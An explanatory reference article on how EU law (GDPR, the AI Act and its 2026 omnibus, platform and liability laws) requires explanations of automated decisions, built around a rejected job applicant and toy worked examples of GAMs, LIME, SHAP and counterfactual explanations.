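# Luca Nannini and co-authors on putting explainable AI into practice under EU law

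## The problem, the authors and the laws involved

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods for making an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Several EU laws require companies to explain their automated systems to regulators, customers or the people whose cases the systems help decide. Companies can choose the method, but what counts as an explanation varies between laws.

A job applicant rejected by an AI screening tool might ask the employer how much the tool contributed to the decision, which features of her profile counted against her and what data it used. A short explanation in plain language may be enough, provided it is true of her case. An authority inspecting the same tool may need to know whether it steers job adverts away from some demographic groups, which one applicant's explanation cannot show. Inspectors need access to the data, the algorithm and the business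 decisions behind it, and they can get it because they keep what they see confidential. If rejected applicants then sue for discrimination, the court needs evidence of which features the model uses, how much weight each one has and whether the system meets its legal requirements. The company then has a motive to explain as little as it can, since its explanation may become evidence against it.

The hiring example comes from *Operationalizing Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the European Union Regulatory Ecosystem*, a 2024 article by Nannini, Alonso-Moral and colleagues in the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. They tried to work out what explanations EU law as a whole requires. They call the three settings (oversight by an authority, service to a user, litigation) contexts of use. To their knowledge, nobody had yet examined explainability requirements across the EU's data, AI and platform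 laws together. They searched EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, for binding laws in those areas and kept those with provisions on algorithmic transparency or explainability. Several researchers then coded each provision by what someone must explain and to whom.

The claim to be first is strongest when read narrowly. Earlier surveys by Hacker and Passoth and by Ebers already covered the EU's data protection law alongside the draft AI Act, and the article cites both. The article adds the two big platform laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and a proposed directive on liability for AI. Its coverage of data law is thinner than the claim suggests. The authors treat the Data Act and the Data Governance Act as peripheral and give neither a row in their table of provisions, so "data law" in the article means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers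 personal data and some automated decisions.

### The authors

Luca Nannini wrote the article with four staff members of the University of Santiago de Compostela, where he was an industrial doctoral student while working at the Spanish IT company Minsait. Two of these co-authors, Senén Barro and Alejandro Catalá, supervised his thesis on explainability in process mining, which he defended in November 2024, according to *PhD Defense* (2024), a notice from CiTIUS, the university's AI research centre. He now works at Piccadilly Labs. He says in his StandICT.eu profile, *Luca Nannini*, that he leads the drafting of the transparency standard in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint committee through which two European standards bodies draft technical standards for the AI Act.

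Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK in *Explainability in AI Policies*, the forerunner of the 2024 article, and found that policymakers often worked with coarse notions of what an explanation is. In *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, also from 2024, Nannini focused on the AI Act alone and proposed a framework for addressing the tension between giving people meaningful explanations and the risks of doing so. His more recent work has moved towards compliance. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) map the duties of companies that sell AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement.

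### Models that people can read, and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. For example, a screening tool might give two points for each year of relevant experience and five for a required certificate, and reject everyone below twenty. Anyone with the scoring sheet can see that an applicant with four years' experience and the certificate failed because she had only thirteen points. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable. A deep neural network with millions of parameters has no such sheet, so developers usually add an explanation afterwards, or "post hoc". They often do this by varying the inputs, recording how the outputs change and building a simpler account from the results.

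The scoring sheet is the model itself, whereas a post-hoc explanation is a separate claim about the model and can be false. Even a true explanation can mislead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give an example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A woman who is refused a loan is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. This is correct about the model, since changing only that number changes the output to approval. So she plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. But her plan relies on assumptions the bank never confirmed, including that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good as exactly $14,000, and that being two years older makes no difference.

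Both assumptions can be wrong when the model is complicated. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. In their example, someone who goes further in the recommended direction is refused again. They accept that a bank might be unlikely to use such an erratic model, but argue that the applicant cannot assume this or check it from the explanation. They propose that the provider state, next to each explanation, which conclusions the recipient may draw from it.

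Nannini told Mueller, in *5 Q’s for Luca Nannini, Explainable AI researcher*, that developers should first ask whether a simpler model would do, since linear regression is good enough for many problems. He also thought developers do not always need to look inside the black box if there are other provable grounds for trust, such as reporting on data and model quality and monitoring after release.

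The vocabulary is less settled than one might hope. In their 2023 review Nannini and colleagues found no consensus on the definitions of explainability and interpretability, even among people who work on AI standards. A workable set for reading the laws is this:

- *Transparency* is the broadest term. It means openness about a system, beginning with the fact that AI is in use and extending to its documentation, data and known limits.
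- *Interpretability*, in the 2023 review, is a person's ability to understand directly how a system gets from inputs to outputs, as with the scoring sheet. (In the interview with Mueller, Nannini had described it as a property of the system instead.)
- *Explainability* is the ability to communicate something informative about workings that are too complex to take in directly.

Explainability depends on who needs the explanation. According to the 2023 review, a person subject to a decision may need grounds to contest it, a developer needs help finding faults, and an auditor has to judge whether the system is fit for release. A company that published every parameter of its network would be very transparent, but a rejected applicant still wouldn't know why they were rejected.

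### Who owes the explanation

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and divides those duties by role. The *provider* develops a system and places it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it. In the hiring case, the provider would typically be a software company and the deployer the employer, while the applicant is an *affected person*. An employer that builds a tool for its own use has both sets of duties.

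In their 2024 article, Nannini and colleagues use "provider" for both the company that builds a tool and the employer that deploys it, and "user" for service clients, data subjects and claimants, which here means the applicant. This keeps their mapping compact but obscures the employer's dependence on the builder for information. Article 86 of the final Act, which was Article 68(c) in the draft they analysed, gives people a right to explanation, meaning a legal claim to be told how an automated system contributed to a decision about them. The applicant makes that claim against the deployer, so the employer has to answer for a tool that another company built and can pass on only what it knows about that tool.

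Most of the duties that bear on explanation apply to *high-risk systems*, a legal category that does not imply a system is especially likely to fail. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, which the Act bans; high, which it permits under strict duties; limited; and minimal or none. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its use. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software for recruitment. The Commission also uses a hiring decision to illustrate why the Act exists, because it is hard to tell whether a system treated someone unfairly if nobody can find out why it reached its output.

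The technology inside a hiring tool makes little difference to how the AI Act classifies it. In their 2026 paper, Nannini and colleagues place an AI agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails in the same high-risk category, under point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. They add that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions also apply to such an agent. An employer may therefore have to give explanations under both laws.

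### How a standard comes to carry legal weight

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For instance, a provider must make its system transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Nannini and colleagues complained in 2024 that the Act contained no standards or procedures for judging how much transparency is enough, which left the assessment largely to the provider's discretion.

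EU product law usually fills such gaps with technical standards. The legislators set the requirement in a binding regulation. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies for a standard that turns the requirement into something engineers can build and test against, and a committee of experts drafts it. Once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, it counts as a *harmonised standard* under the Act. A provider whose system follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

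Providers can ignore the standard, but they then have to demonstrate compliance some other way, which usually costs more and leaves them less certain of the result. Authorities can rebut the presumption with evidence. It also covers only what the standard covers, so a provider that follows a standard on transparency gains no presumption about the quality of its training data. And while it protects the provider in its dealings with authorities, it doesn't ensure that the employer has a good answer for the applicant.

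### The timetable

The GDPR has applied since 2018. The AI Act is taking effect in stages, and its schedule has changed since the 2024 article came out. The article's authors worked from a text the Council released in February 2024, when the duties for hiring tools were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed those duties. The legislators blame late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities in its second recital. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

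These are the dates that matter here, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline of October 2026 gives them for the AI Act:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The GDPR starts to apply |
| 12 July 2024 | The final AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's general provisions and first bans apply |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including most transparency duties in Article 50 (Article 52 in the draft) |
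| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The timeline also gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus. That appears to be a slip, because the regulation itself dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

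It is doubtful that the applicant could rely on her Article 86 right to an explanation today. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which kept its original date, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems. For hiring tools and other high-risk systems, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of providers and deployers. The rule that makes a hiring tool high-risk therefore does not apply until December 2027.

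Another change in the European Union regulation may have a longer-lasting effect. When a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the new start date, the Act will bind its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private employer that installs a screening tool in mid-2027 and does not change its design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as it keeps the tool. A rejected applicant would then have to rely on the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the employer may well reply that a recruiter made the final choice.

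## How the authors map EU law onto kinds of explanation

Nannini and colleagues built their map by hand from the laws they found in their EUR-Lex search. Over repeated rounds, they coded both the binding articles and the recitals, which explain the articles but have no binding force of their own. They also recorded who gives, receives or interprets each explanation. The codebook is available separately, but the paper does not report how often the coders agreed.

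Two features of the search matter for the hiring example. The authors say they focused on binding laws, but they included the AI Liability Directive, which was only a proposal. They also searched only laws on data, AI and platforms, so they left out EU non-discrimination law, even though their court example is a discrimination suit.

### The table of provisions

The authors sort what someone must explain into three explainability dimensions, adapted from earlier work by Georgieva and colleagues on putting AI ethics into practice:

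- *Data* covers the databases behind a system and the output it produces, including whose data they are.
- *Process* covers the system's architecture and capabilities.
- *Business* covers the choices that shaped the system, whether people know they are dealing with it, and its social effects.

An "x" in the table means that the provision mentions a dimension explicitly. A tilde (~) marks legal ambiguity, where the provision could be read as covering the dimension but doesn't clearly do so. These are four of the table's 14 rows, with the AI Act's final article numbers:

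| Provision | Data | Process | Business | Gives the explanation | Receives or interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g), 15(1)(h) | ~ | ~ | x | Provider | User receives |
| AI Act, Article 13(1), (3) | x | x | – | – | Provider interprets |
| AI Act, Article 86 | x | x | x | Provider | User receives |
| Digital Services Act, Article 69(2)(d), (5) | ~ | x | x | Provider | Auditor receives |

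"Provider" here includes deployers, and "auditor" means an oversight body or someone acting for one. In the full table, auditors receive the explanation in six rows and users in another six. In the other two rows, which cover Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, the provider or deployer has to interpret the system for itself.

Eleven of the 14 rows contain at least one tilde, so the coders found most of these provisions unclear about what they cover. Only the row for Article 86 has an explicit mark in all three columns, but it is one of the least reliable rows because the article's final wording is narrower than the authors' description of it.

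### Six types of explanation

The table covers what a company must explain and to whom. For the form an explanation can take, the authors borrow six types from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Quod erat demonstrandum*. The applicant who fell short on the scoring sheet described earlier, with four years' experience and the certificate, might get any of these explanations:

| Type | What it explains | Hiring example |
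|---|---|---|
| Computational | How the algorithm produced the output | The tool gave her eight points for experience and five for the certificate, which makes 13. |
| Mechanistic | Why the output came out that way | The tool rejects everyone below twenty, and she had 13. |
| Justificatory | Why someone considers the output right | The employer chose twenty because less experienced recruits had often struggled in the job. |
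| Causal | Which factors caused the output, and how | Her short work history cost her the interview. With eight years' experience she would have scored 21. |
| Informative | What the output implies | No recruiter will see this application, but she can apply again with more experience. |
| Cautionary | How uncertain the output is | The tool sometimes misreads employment dates, so her total may be wrong. |

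The authors say the types are neither mutually exclusive nor rigid. The first two examples could easily be one sentence.

The table has no column for types of explanation, so the law is linked less closely to types than to dimensions, and the authors describe only tendencies. Computational and mechanistic explanations suit data and process, and XAI methods can help produce them. Justificatory and causal explanations suit business questions, with technical support, and could serve as evidence open to cross-examination in court. Informative and cautionary explanations help people or organisations decide what to do next.

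An employer therefore can't use the mapping to determine which type of explanation a given legal article requires. The mapping also provides no way to grade an explanation. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish epistemological and psychological perspectives for judging quality, but the 2024 paper uses only their types of explanation.

### What the GDPR gives the applicant

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and to tell them the expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains someone's data, and Article 15 applies when the person asks for access to it.

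Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, list three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in Recital 71.

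Lawyers have long disagreed about whether all this amounts to a right to explanation. In his review of the debate, Nannini puts Selbst and Powles among those who think it does. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi see only a narrower right to be told that an automated system exists and how it generally works. State and colleagues argue that the right to contest a decision would mean little if people couldn't at least partly understand the decision.

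Nannini and colleagues sided mostly with the sceptics in 2024. They thought the applicant would presumably learn only about her personal data, and nothing about the system's rationale or the design choices behind it. Any human contribution to the decision would probably take it outside Article 22, and business secrecy would give the company a further reason to withhold information. (Their table nevertheless has an explicit "business" mark for Articles 13 to 15. That can be squared with the text if the mark refers to the consequences of processing, since they count social effects under business.)

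They also wrote that there was no precedent from the EU's Court of Justice, which was already out of date when the article appeared in April 2024. In December 2023 the Court had decided the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), about a German credit agency that scores people's ability to pay and leaves lenders to decide what to do with the scores. Nannini reports in his other 2024 paper that the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it.

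By the same reasoning, an employer probably can't avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter sign off on every rejection the tool recommends. The authors' reading still looks right for a recruiter who reads each CV and treats the score as one factor among several. Cases in between will depend largely on evidence of how recruiters actually behave, which is hard for an applicant to get.

The Court went further in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. She has to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her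 how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The judgment settles the main dispute about the GDPR against the sceptics, at least for decisions that count as automated under Article 22. The applicant can ask how the tool used her data to reject her, and a list of the data is not an adequate answer. She is not entitled to the source code or an account of every design choice, so part of the authors' narrower reading still holds.

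Trade secrets have also become a weaker defence than the authors expected. Companies still have the incentive to keep quiet that the authors described, but they no longer have the final say on what is secret. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. An Amsterdam appeal court had already ruled in 2023 that the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola could not use trade secrets to deny drivers access to their data. Nannini adds, however, that workers still find it hard to see how such platforms process their data.

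The text of Article 22 may change too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording it through an omnibus separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends only the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. That would make it easier for employers to automate rejections openly, but they would still owe the applicant the safeguards that come with the exception.

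### What the AI Act requires, and for whom

The 2024 article is inconsistent about whom Article 13 of the AI Act serves. When discussing explanations for users, Nannini and colleagues say Articles 13 and 50 require enough transparency for providers, users and affected individuals to understand a system. But their table lists only the provider or deployer as interpreting anything under Article 13.

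The final text supports the table. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use are also for deployers. Part of the confusion probably comes from the 2021 draft, where "user" meant the organisation using the system. Nannini writes elsewhere that the final version directs the interpretability requirements towards providers instead of users, which isn't quite right either, because providers owe the transparency to deployers.

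So the applicant has no claim under Article 13, but she benefits indirectly, because an employer that doesn't understand its tool can't explain a rejection. The instructions must state how accurate the tool is, which known circumstances could affect its accuracy and what risks it may pose to fundamental rights. The provider must also describe the tool's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", and its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A software company could argue that it has nothing to describe if its tool has no such capacity.

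Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The authors read its provision on interpreting outputs as leaving the choice of XAI method to the provider, with no reference standard for whether the method is suitable or accurate. The provision may not require an XAI method at all. Nannini cites Panigutti and colleagues, who used AI exam proctoring as a test case and found that documentation, instructions and organisational measures could satisfy the transparency and oversight requirements. The authors' point about provider discretion therefore still holds under the final Act, and the limits of that discretion will have to be set in technical standards.

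Article 50 adds a duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with certain AI systems, such as chatbots. An applicant interviewed by a chatbot would learn that it was a chatbot, but not why it rejected her.

Article 86 is the provision she would use, but the authors describe it incorrectly. They say it covers the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the employer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The page doesn't mention parameters or input data. The authors' wording matches the Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, which the legislators later changed. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, quoted the "main elements" wording before the Act was adopted.

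This undercuts the explicit "data" mark in the table. It also makes two of the authors' questions less pressing: whether "input data" includes training data, and whether "parameters" means feature relevance. A vaguer question replaces them, which is whether the main elements of a rejection could be the two or three features that mattered most or only the employer's stated reasons. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that what people learn under Article 86 must enable them to challenge a decision effectively. On that view, an employer that said only "you did not meet our threshold" would not have explained enough.

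### Does Article 86 cover the rejected applicant?

Nannini and co-authors turn the conditions for using Article 86 into five questions. These can be applied, for example, to a job applicant whom an employer rejects after an AI tool has scored and ranked her CV.

1. **Is the system high-risk?** Recruitment tools are on the Annex III list, so the answer is yes once the high-risk rules apply to them in December 2027. There is also a prior question. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* begins by asking whether the software counts as AI under the Act at all, since some automated decision-making systems do not. A points sheet that a manager wrote by hand probably falls outside. A model trained on past hiring decisions would normally count.

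2. **Does an exemption apply?** The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four, all for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. They cover narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a human has already completed, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, and preparatory tasks. Software that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify. A tool that profiles people is always high-risk, however, and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is almost certainly profiling. The provider makes the first assessment, which it has to document and show to the authorities on request.

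3. **Did the decision affect her seriously enough?** It must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. Losing a chance at a job should normally be significant enough. The last part turns on her own view, so she doesn't have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation.

4. **Does the GDPR already give her this right?** Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't provide the same right. If the tool rejected her automatically, or the recruiter relied heavily on its score, she would use Article 15 of the GDPR. If the recruiter gave the score some weight but made a real decision, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply and Article 86 can fill the gap.

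5. **Are trade secrets involved?** Nannini's test asks whether the information is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been the subject of reasonable steps to keep it that way. If so, the company can protect it, for instance through confidentiality agreements or restricted access. Article 86 also gives way to exceptions in EU or national law. A short account of why the tool ranked her low should rarely expose anything secret, though the exact weights might.

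She therefore ordinarily passes the test from December 2027. The fourth question matters most in practice, and the Court's case law has changed the answer since the authors' 2024 article. On their narrow reading of the GDPR, Article 86 would have covered almost every applicant whose case had involved a recruiter. After SCHUFA, some of those applicants instead have a GDPR claim, which they can make now.

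AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 can be useful, despite the objection that it adds little if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The hiring case supports that conclusion, because Article 86 requires only that the employer decide "on the basis of" the tool's output, not that the decision be solely automated. The uncertain boundary could still delay the applicant because, unlike the employer, she doesn't know how much the recruiter relied on the score.

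### What authorities and courts can demand

The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act mostly help authorities. Five of their six rows in the table list an auditor as the recipient of the explanation. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms may have to explain the "design, the logic, the functioning and the testing of their algorithmic systems". The Commission can also inspect algorithms and order access to databases. The Digital Markets Act gives it similar powers over gatekeepers, the companies that control access to important digital markets. These laws would matter to the applicant if a large job platform had hidden adverts from people like her, but the explanation would still go to the authority rather than to her.

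Nannini and colleagues expected the AI Liability Directive to help people in court. Under the proposal as they describe it, claimants could have sought disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. A court could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output if the defendant had breached a duty of care (such as one under the AI Act), the breach had probably influenced the output, and the output had caused the damage. The defendant could still have rebutted the presumption.

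Even so, the authors doubted that claimants would gain much. They thought a provider could defend itself by showing that its system complied with its own instructions and documentation, so people could not rely on explanations as evidence.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. As a result, two of the table's 14 rows no longer apply, and the authors' hiring lawsuit loses its route to a court-ordered audit. The withdrawal also removes the presumption that the authors feared would discourage companies from using XAI. A company may still worry that its explanations will be used against it, but whether they can be now depends on other laws and on national rules of evidence.

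The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 fills only part of the gap. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

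A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system could use these rules, but the rejected applicant generally could not, because the directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. She would have to sue under discrimination law or another national claim, using whatever explanation she had already obtained from the employer. The authors' doubts about how much EU law would help people like her in court have held up, although the proposal they were assessing has since been withdrawn.

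## Choosing explanation methods for an AI hiring system

Nannini and colleagues set their hiring example on an online job platform that uses AI to advertise vacancies and screen applicants. They suggest explanation techniques for each of their three contexts of use:

| Context of use | Who asks | What they need | What the company wants to protect | Suggested techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The Commission, a national authority or an auditor acting for one | Evidence of whether the system disadvantages some groups | Trade secrets and other people's personal data | Generalised additive models, aggregated counterfactual scenarios |
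| User service | A rejected applicant | The main reasons for her own rejection, in terms she can follow | Trade secrets, and the system itself against gaming | LIME, interactive counterfactuals |
| Litigation | Claimants and the court | The features the model uses and their weights | Trade secrets and its own defence | Generalised additive models, anonymised counterfactual scenarios |

The auditor sets the scope of an inspection and largely decides when an explanation is sufficient. For applicants, Nannini and co-authors suggest combining charts with plain text and testing the result on different groups of users. In court, the company could add informative explanations of its design criteria and cautionary ones about uncertainty. Their advice is tentative, and they want companies to consult the people affected and take guidance from non-discrimination law before choosing a technique.

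### How the techniques work

Nannini and colleagues include no calculations, so the example here is this reference's own. Suppose a screening tool uses this formula, where "certificate" is 1 for applicants who have one and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{score} = 30 + 4 \times \text{years of experience} + 10 \times \text{certificate} - 3 \times \text{months of career gap}$$

The pass mark is 50. An applicant with five years' experience, no certificate and a two-month gap scores 30 + 20 + 0 − 6 = 44, so the tool rejects her.

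**Generalised additive models (GAMs)** add up a separate contribution from each feature. The toy formula is a very simple GAM in which each contribution is a straight line, but contributions can also be curves. A model might ignore gaps of under six months, for example, and penalise longer ones steeply. An inspector can plot each curve to see how that feature affects every applicant. The curves are the model itself, as with the scoring sheet described earlier.

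**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is for models that nobody can read directly. It creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, gets the model's score for each and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. LIME should recover the toy tool's weights of 4, 10 and −3, because that tool is already linear. With a neural network, the weights would differ from one applicant to the next. Bordt, Finck and colleagues point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the weights would also depend on LIME's settings, including the number of copies and how sharply LIME discounts copies that differ more from the original.

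**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among her features. It starts from a comparison group, switches the features to her values one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. The result can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For feature *i* out of *n*, the contribution is

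$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, and *v(S)* is the average score when the features in *S* have her values and the rest come from the comparison group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

A linear model needs none of this averaging. Each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between her value and the average. Suppose the average applicant has six years' experience, half a certificate (half of applicants have one) and a one-month gap, which gives a score of 56:

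| Feature | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 4 × (5 − 6) | −4 |
| Certificate | 10 × (0 − 0.5) | −5 |
| Career gap | −3 × (2 − 1) | −3 |

The contributions add up to −12, which is the difference between 56 and 44.

**Counterfactual explanations** describe a change, usually a small one, that would have altered the outcome. With a certificate, the applicant would have scored 54 and passed. She would also have passed, with exactly 50, if she'd had another 18 months' experience or no career gap. All three explanations are true, and the employer can choose which one to send.

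SHAP ranks the gap last because the average applicant has one too, but the counterfactuals show that it lowered her score by six points, exactly the amount by which she fell short. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) similarly reports that the size of the attributions failed to identify the decisions that bias had changed. It proposes an audit method that instead changes the features that may stand in for a protected characteristic and checks the effect on the decision.

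### What each technique gives away

An auditor who sees the toy formula learns that it deducts three points for every month out of work. A gap in employment may reflect parental leave, which women take more often than men, so the tool could disadvantage women without recording anyone's sex. The formula alone doesn't prove this. The auditor would also need to know who has gaps and why, and whether the employer can justify the penalty.

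Nannini and colleagues recommend GAMs partly because they could show regulators the effect of each feature "while protecting raw parameters". That seems too optimistic, because the full set of curves in any GAM, plus a constant, is the model. In the toy case, the slope of each line is the parameter. The company can keep its model secret only if the inspector keeps the curves confidential or sees just some of them.

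GAMs also help only if the company uses one. Nannini and co-authors acknowledge that GAMs have limited use where the system is a complex neural network. A company could train a GAM to imitate its network, but the GAM would then be only a post-hoc explanation.

Their remark about SHAP is harder to defend. They present LIME as the intuitive choice for applicants and say that SHAP requires "disclosure of global model mechanics", which could reveal intellectual property. But SHAP can work without the model's code, using only a comparison group and the model's output for many combinations of features. Bordt and colleagues used a version of this kind, Kernel SHAP, for their models that weren't based on trees. Some faster versions use the model's internals, but the company can run those itself and give the applicant only the results. In the toy case, LIME would reveal more than SHAP because its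 output is the company's own weights. The applicant couldn't work out those weights from her three SHAP values unless she also knew the averages.

The interactive counterfactual tool is a more serious leak if it displays scores. Anyone who knows the three features and guesses that the formula is linear needs only four queries:

| Years | Certificate | Gap in months | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
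| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | The starting score |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 | +4 per year |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | +10 for a certificate |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 27 | −3 per month |

Copying a tool that returned only "pass" or "fail" would take more queries and would reveal the weights only relative to one another. Real models have many more features and are rarely linear, so copying one would take far more work.

Nannini and co-authors recommend access controls and differential privacy, which adds noise so that outputs reveal little about any one person in the data. Access controls, such as a limit on the number of queries, directly help hide the formula. Differential privacy would do less, because it mainly protects the people in the data.

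### Whether the risk of litigation discourages explanation

Nannini and colleagues feared that companies would avoid explainable AI because explanations could help claimants in court. The withdrawal of the liability directive gave companies less reason to do so, but a claimant may still be able to use an explanation as evidence in a discrimination case. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) describes the same tension in a hypothetical hiring platform, where clear reasons for rejection help candidates but expose the company to liability under employment law.

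However, an employer that refuses to give any information also takes a risk, because the refusal can count towards a presumption of discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice held this in *Meister* (C-415/10), a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers for the view that contract and tort law can encourage companies to use XAI, since it lets a deployer identify the specific cause of harm. An employer might, for example, use an explanation in its defence to show that the fault lay in the software it had bought.

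The threat of a lawsuit therefore probably affects which explanation a company gives more than whether it gives one, especially where the law already requires an explanation. In the toy case, an employer worried about a lawsuit would tell the applicant about the certificate and leave out the gap.

### Evidence on whether explanations work

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom to choose makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable wherever the company and the recipient have opposing interests. They tested the idea on small public datasets:

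- **Different methods.** They applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person's income, using US census data with 12 features. SHAP gave age a strong influence, whereas a method based on counterfactuals put the most weight on capital gains.
- **Many counterfactuals.** In German credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.
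- **Different models.** They then compared two credit models with similar accuracy (76% and 74%). For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations even where they agreed.
- **Meaningless models.** On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

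SHAP values also depend on the comparison group. If the employer in the toy example compares the applicant with people who average a two-month gap, the contribution of her gap changes from −3 to zero, although her score is still 44.

The methods disagree partly because they are designed to answer different questions. Bordt and colleagues accept this but argue that a company can still pick the question that suits it. Their experiments show that companies have this freedom but don't measure how often companies abuse it, and none of the datasets concerns hiring. They expect much of their criticism not to apply to inherently interpretable models, though they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings.

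They advise an examiner who can query the system to ignore the company's explanations and test it directly. An auditor of the toy tool could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the career gap. Nannini and colleagues cite this paper when they discuss liability, yet still suggest LIME and counterfactuals for rejected applicants. The suggestion is defensible, because an applicant usually can't run her own tests and an imperfect explanation may be the best she can get. It would be safer if the employer had to commit to the method and the comparison group before any dispute began.

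The exam-proctoring case by Panigutti and colleagues (2023) suggests that companies can meet the AI Act's transparency and oversight requirements without XAI. The system in that case uses a camera feed to estimate whether a student is cheating. The requirements mostly concern what deployers and overseers need, so the case doesn't show that a student accused of cheating would get an adequate explanation. According to Nannini and co-authors, Panigutti and colleagues also warned that XAI explanations can be unstable and can make people rely too heavily on the system.

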